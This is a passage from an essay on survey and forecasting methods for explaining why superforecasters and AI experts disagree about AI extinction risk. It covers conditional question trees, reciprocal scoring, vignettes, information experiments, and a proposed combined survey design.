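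By the superforecasters' ratings, nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than any of the ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions with answers due in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. This comparison isn't very demanding, because people on those sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. Individual respondents also had a large effect on the results. The warning-shot question ranked first among the 2030 questions mainly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

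The trees are most useful for comparing frameworks, because they show where people would draw opposite lessons from the same event. The two camps' average estimates moved in opposite directions on three questions, two from the interviews and one from a forecasting site. The first interview question supposed that by 2030 a panel of scientists had concluded that extinction-level pathogens were possible and would become cheap to make. Superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate of AI extinction risk by 1.9, while experts would multiply theirs by 0.8. The second supposed that no AI system by 2070 was both generally capable and apparently aligned. Superforecasters would then multiply their estimate by 0.8 on average, and experts by 1.5. But the 2070 condition would also be met if nobody had built a generally capable system at all. Superforecasters may have pictured slow progress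 while experts pictured a dangerous system, in which case the two camps interpreted the question differently.

Only five or six experts answered each of these questions, and the ratings were unstable. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute ratings and their 20-minute ratings two months later was 0.03. A question about revenue from AI had no value by anyone's ratings in the first round and ranked second in the next. Some of these changes must reflect better thinking or revised wording, but the instability makes small differences in rank meaningless.

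A tree can also miss a framework that doesn't consist of events. A LessWrong post, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, makes the related point that people who disagree may be thinking in different basic terms, which a list of conditional questions won't capture. Interviews are expensive too. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a language model to split a question into four to eight parts and pick the parts reasonable forecasters would disagree on. That would be much cheaper, but researchers would still have to ask real forecasters whether the model had found their cruxes.

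### Predicting the other side

Researchers can't yet check forecasts about 2100, so reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, which researchers can check immediately. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast.

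The incentive depends on what forecasters expect from each other. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable, because if only one person changes their answer, that person loses the prize. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, the others have to do it too to win.

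This argument assumes that people who work hard expect others who work hard to reach the same answer. Like Aumann's theorem, it relies on a common prior, which people who disagree about AI may lack. A skeptic who believes 0.12% but is paid for matching the concerned group's median of 20% should report 20%, so the gap would disappear from the data even though nobody had changed their mind.

The method has worked for ordinary questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned them to compete for prizes on accuracy, compete on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, or enter a prize lottery. The first two groups made about equally accurate central forecasts, and both did better than the lottery group. The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy,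 so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes the experiment as closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to having two groups predict each other.

An earlier study, in the summer of 2020, used two teams of about a dozen forecasters each. They predicted how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and the two teams' rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this close agreement, their forecasts of deaths were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

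Asking people to predict others' forecasts can also test whether they understand those others. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated what other superforecasters and experts would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% among the fifth who did it worst. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who best understand their opponents' arguments expect less risk. But people often assume that others think as they do. If these forecasters did, those with unusually high forecasts would predict the typical forecast badly, however well they understood the arguments.

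Researchers should ask people separately for their own forecast and for their prediction of the other side's forecast. The prize for matching the other side's answer should apply only to the prediction. If each side predicts the other well and they still disagree, misunderstanding is probably not the main cause. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposes asking forecasters to predict how others judge the quality of explanations and the relevance of questions. This would test whether they know what the other side finds convincing as well as what it forecasts.

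### Giving everyone the same change

Conditional forecasts can mislead because people guess why the condition came about. In an example from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate than in a year without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Researchers can avoid this by stating that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same at first.

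Hypothetical vignettes can also control for differences in inputs. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2022), Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues gave about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts the same figures for the current economy and the same sudden change, such as a rise in interest rates. Respondents predicted the effect on unemployment and inflation, and many described what they had been thinking about. Households tended to expect higher interest rates to raise inflation, whereas experts expected them to lower it. Many households were thinking of firms passing on higher borrowing costs, while many experts were thinking of consumers spending less. Since everyone had the same inputs, most of this difference must have come from how they thought the economy worked.

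An AI vignette could describe a model, released unexpectedly tomorrow, that does any remote job as well as a skilled professional for a tenth of the cost. Respondents would forecast economic growth three years after the release and explain their reasoning. Two people might both expect one extra percentage point of growth, one because few firms would use the model and the other because most would use it but a shortage of electricity would limit them. If the survey collected only forecasts, these two would appear to agree.

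The explanations are an incomplete record of how people think. Andre and colleagues found that survey cues and personal experience affected which mechanism came to mind, so someone who knows of several may write down the one that the wording suggested. Researchers should therefore collect explanations in respondents' own words before showing them a list of possible answers.

### Changing one fact

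A randomised information experiment can show whether an input contributes to a gap between forecasts. Suppose optimists and sceptics differ by 25 percentage points on the chance that AI will raise economic growth above 4%. Researchers tell a random half of each camp what share of firms already use AI every day. If the informed halves differ by only 10 points, different beliefs about that share probably account for much of the gap. If both halves raise their estimates by the same amount, the fact matters to both camps but doesn't explain their disagreement. If their estimates move further apart, the camps probably use different frameworks to interpret the fact.

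If a fact doesn't change people's forecasts, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have already known the fact, disbelieved it or thought it irrelevant. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the uninformed half of each group to guess the figure and the informed half whether they trust it. The passages that Field gave to AI experts had no clear effect, but they made general arguments and didn't correct a particular number.

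*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a longer and more personal attempt to inform people. On 11 March 2026, Soares, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

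| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and people with less prior knowledge changed their answers most. We'd expect this if they learned something that others already knew, but they may also have held their first estimates less firmly (a smaller *k* in the revision formula) or felt more pressure to agree with the speaker.

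People with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates before the talk, and those with less familiarity gave higher ones afterwards. So missing information helps explain why newcomers changed their minds, but it can't explain a disagreement between newcomers and experts, since there was none before the talk.

The study also had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments may have rated their previous knowledge lower. A stronger study would record familiarity in advance, randomly assign people to this talk or one on another subject, and repeat the questions a month later, since an estimate given minutes after a talk may not last.

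### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) models why some forecasters are more accurate than others. It represents everything that determines an event as a single score, and the event happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster's judgement contains information to the extent that it rises and falls with the score, and noise to the extent that it varies for unrelated reasons. Bias is a tendency to be too high or too low across questions.

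In a simplified example, three people each answer 100 questions. They all say 30% for the same 50 questions and 70% for the other 50. Suppose each version of the results in the table were the true one:

| Events that happened among the 30% forecasts | Events that happened among the 70% forecasts | What the forecasts contained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 | Information without bias |
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | Only noise |
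| 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | Information with an upward bias |

The forecasts are identical in all three cases, so researchers can't tell information from noise or bias until they know the outcomes. Repeating the questions would reveal some noise, but not the kind that makes someone give the same mistaken answer twice. Researchers therefore can't apply the model to a single question such as extinction by 2100.

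Satopää and colleagues applied their model to several years of forecasts on geopolitical questions with clear answers. Training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting superforecasters all improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI progress more than Steinhardt or the Metaculus community did.

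Such tournaments could show whether a group consistently expects too little progress, but not why. A cautious prior, a framework that omits a cause of progress and a fear of looking foolish could all produce the same bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also calls extending track records to long-range questions an open problem.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much a forecaster thinks they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. One side definitely has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

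Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants policymakers to ask experts two questions in addition to the probability: how strong is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? If *C* is the evidence for, *N* the evidence against and *I* the remaining ignorance, then

*C* + *N* + *I* = 1

belief = *C*

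plausibility = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Lohn applies this to the starting medians in the 2023 debate, which were 0.1% and 25%, and shows that the two groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
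| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

These figures are invented, because nobody asked the participants Lohn's questions. If they were accurate, the groups would agree on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it, so more arguments about how AI might kill everyone would do little to bring them together. The participants' reasons suggest that their actual disagreement was different, because the concerned group cited positive evidence for catastrophe, such as the fate of less intelligent species.

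Lohn's probability formula leaves out background priors. Someone with no evidence either way gets zero divided by zero, even if they think catastrophes are generally rare. Respondents would have to decide whether to count such a prior as evidence, and two people with the same opinion might decide differently. Lohn also concedes that different rules for combining experts can give strange and varied results. For two experts with beliefs of 15% and 20% who treat everything else as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined plausibility of 4.2% and another gives 32%. Researchers can avoid that problem by reporting each person's answers separately, which is also more useful for explaining disagreement.

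### One survey that combines the methods

Each of these methods leaves at least two sources mixed together, but a single survey could combine several of them. The design below uses US economic growth as its main outcome, because forecasters will eventually see the result. The same structure would work for catastrophe, except for the scoring.

| Order | What respondents do | Source it helps identify | What remains confounded |
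|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast growth in 2045–49 if AI never improves beyond today's level | Background views of the economy | Priors and ordinary economic models |
| 2 | Forecast growth with everything taken into account, in one of two random answer formats | Elicitation | All other sources |
| 3 | Give probabilities for three fixed scenarios of AI's abilities in 2040, then forecast growth in each | Pace or effects | Different pictures of the same scenario |
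| 4 | Explain in their own words how AI changes growth in the fastest scenario | Framework | Reasons people can't or won't report |
| 5 | Read one randomly assigned fact, about either AI adoption or an unrelated subject | One input | Trust in the fact |
| 6 | Repeat the forecast from step 2 in the same format | Noise, among those who read the unrelated fact | Memory of the first answer |
| 7 | Predict the median forecast of another profession, for a prize | Misunderstanding | Luck, and assuming that others agree |
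| 8 | Say whether they would support a costly precaution if the risk were exactly 5% | Value judgements | Views about whether the precaution works |
| 9 | State their profession, country and politics | Differences between groups | Training, information and selection |

The forecast without further AI progress helps separate disagreement about the effects of AI from disagreement about the ordinary economy, which the existing surveys mix together. Suppose two economists expect growth of 1.5% and 2.5% in the fastest scenario, and 1.2% and 2.2% without further progress. Both think AI will add 0.3 percentage points, so they disagree only about the ordinary economy. A decomposition of the scenario forecasts alone would count this as disagreement about the effects of AI.

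Setting the scenarios in 2040 also gives AI several years to affect the economy before the growth period starts. The scenarios should specify how the abilities arose and which laws are in force, so that people don't have to guess. Random answer formats are worth using because seemingly unimportant changes in wording can have large effects on answers. Grace and colleagues point out that these effects suggest even a group's average answer may not be accurate.

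The repeated forecast gives a simple estimate of noise. If each answer is a settled belief plus an independent random error, the difference between a person's two answers contains two such errors, so

noise variance = variance of the differences / 2

Suppose the first forecasts have a variance of 4 across people, and the differences between first and second forecasts have a variance of 2. The noise variance is then 1, or a quarter of the total. This estimate is low because people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it. Asking again two weeks later would reduce that problem, but news in the meantime could change people's minds. Among people who read the fact about AI adoption, the change between steps 2 and 6 also includes the effect of that fact. Comparing their changes with those of the others isolates this effect.

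Background questions come last because asking people about their party or profession first may prompt them to answer as loyal members of that group. People's profession and country won't change during the survey, but how much they think they know about AI might, so the organisers should record familiarity with AI at recruitment, some weeks earlier. This would avoid the weakness in Kestin and Soares's design.

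The experiment in step 5 needs the most people. It compares informed and uninformed members of two camps, so each of the four groups has a quarter of the sample. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,400 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting the fact's effect if it narrows the gap between the camps by 0.3 standard deviations. If people's first and second forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, comparing changes instead of final answers reduces this to about 560. The LEAP panel has a little over 300 experts, so researchers would have to recruit more or choose a fact with a large effect.

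Even with enough people, the survey couldn't fully separate priors from inputs. Two respondents might imagine the same scenario, describe the same mechanism, react to the fact in the same way and still expect different growth. Researchers could ask each respondent where their number came from. If one cites a study, researchers can show it to the other and see whether the gap closes. If one says that the world usually changes slowly, the remaining gap could come from a prior, or it could reflect evidence that the person absorbed long ago and can no longer name.
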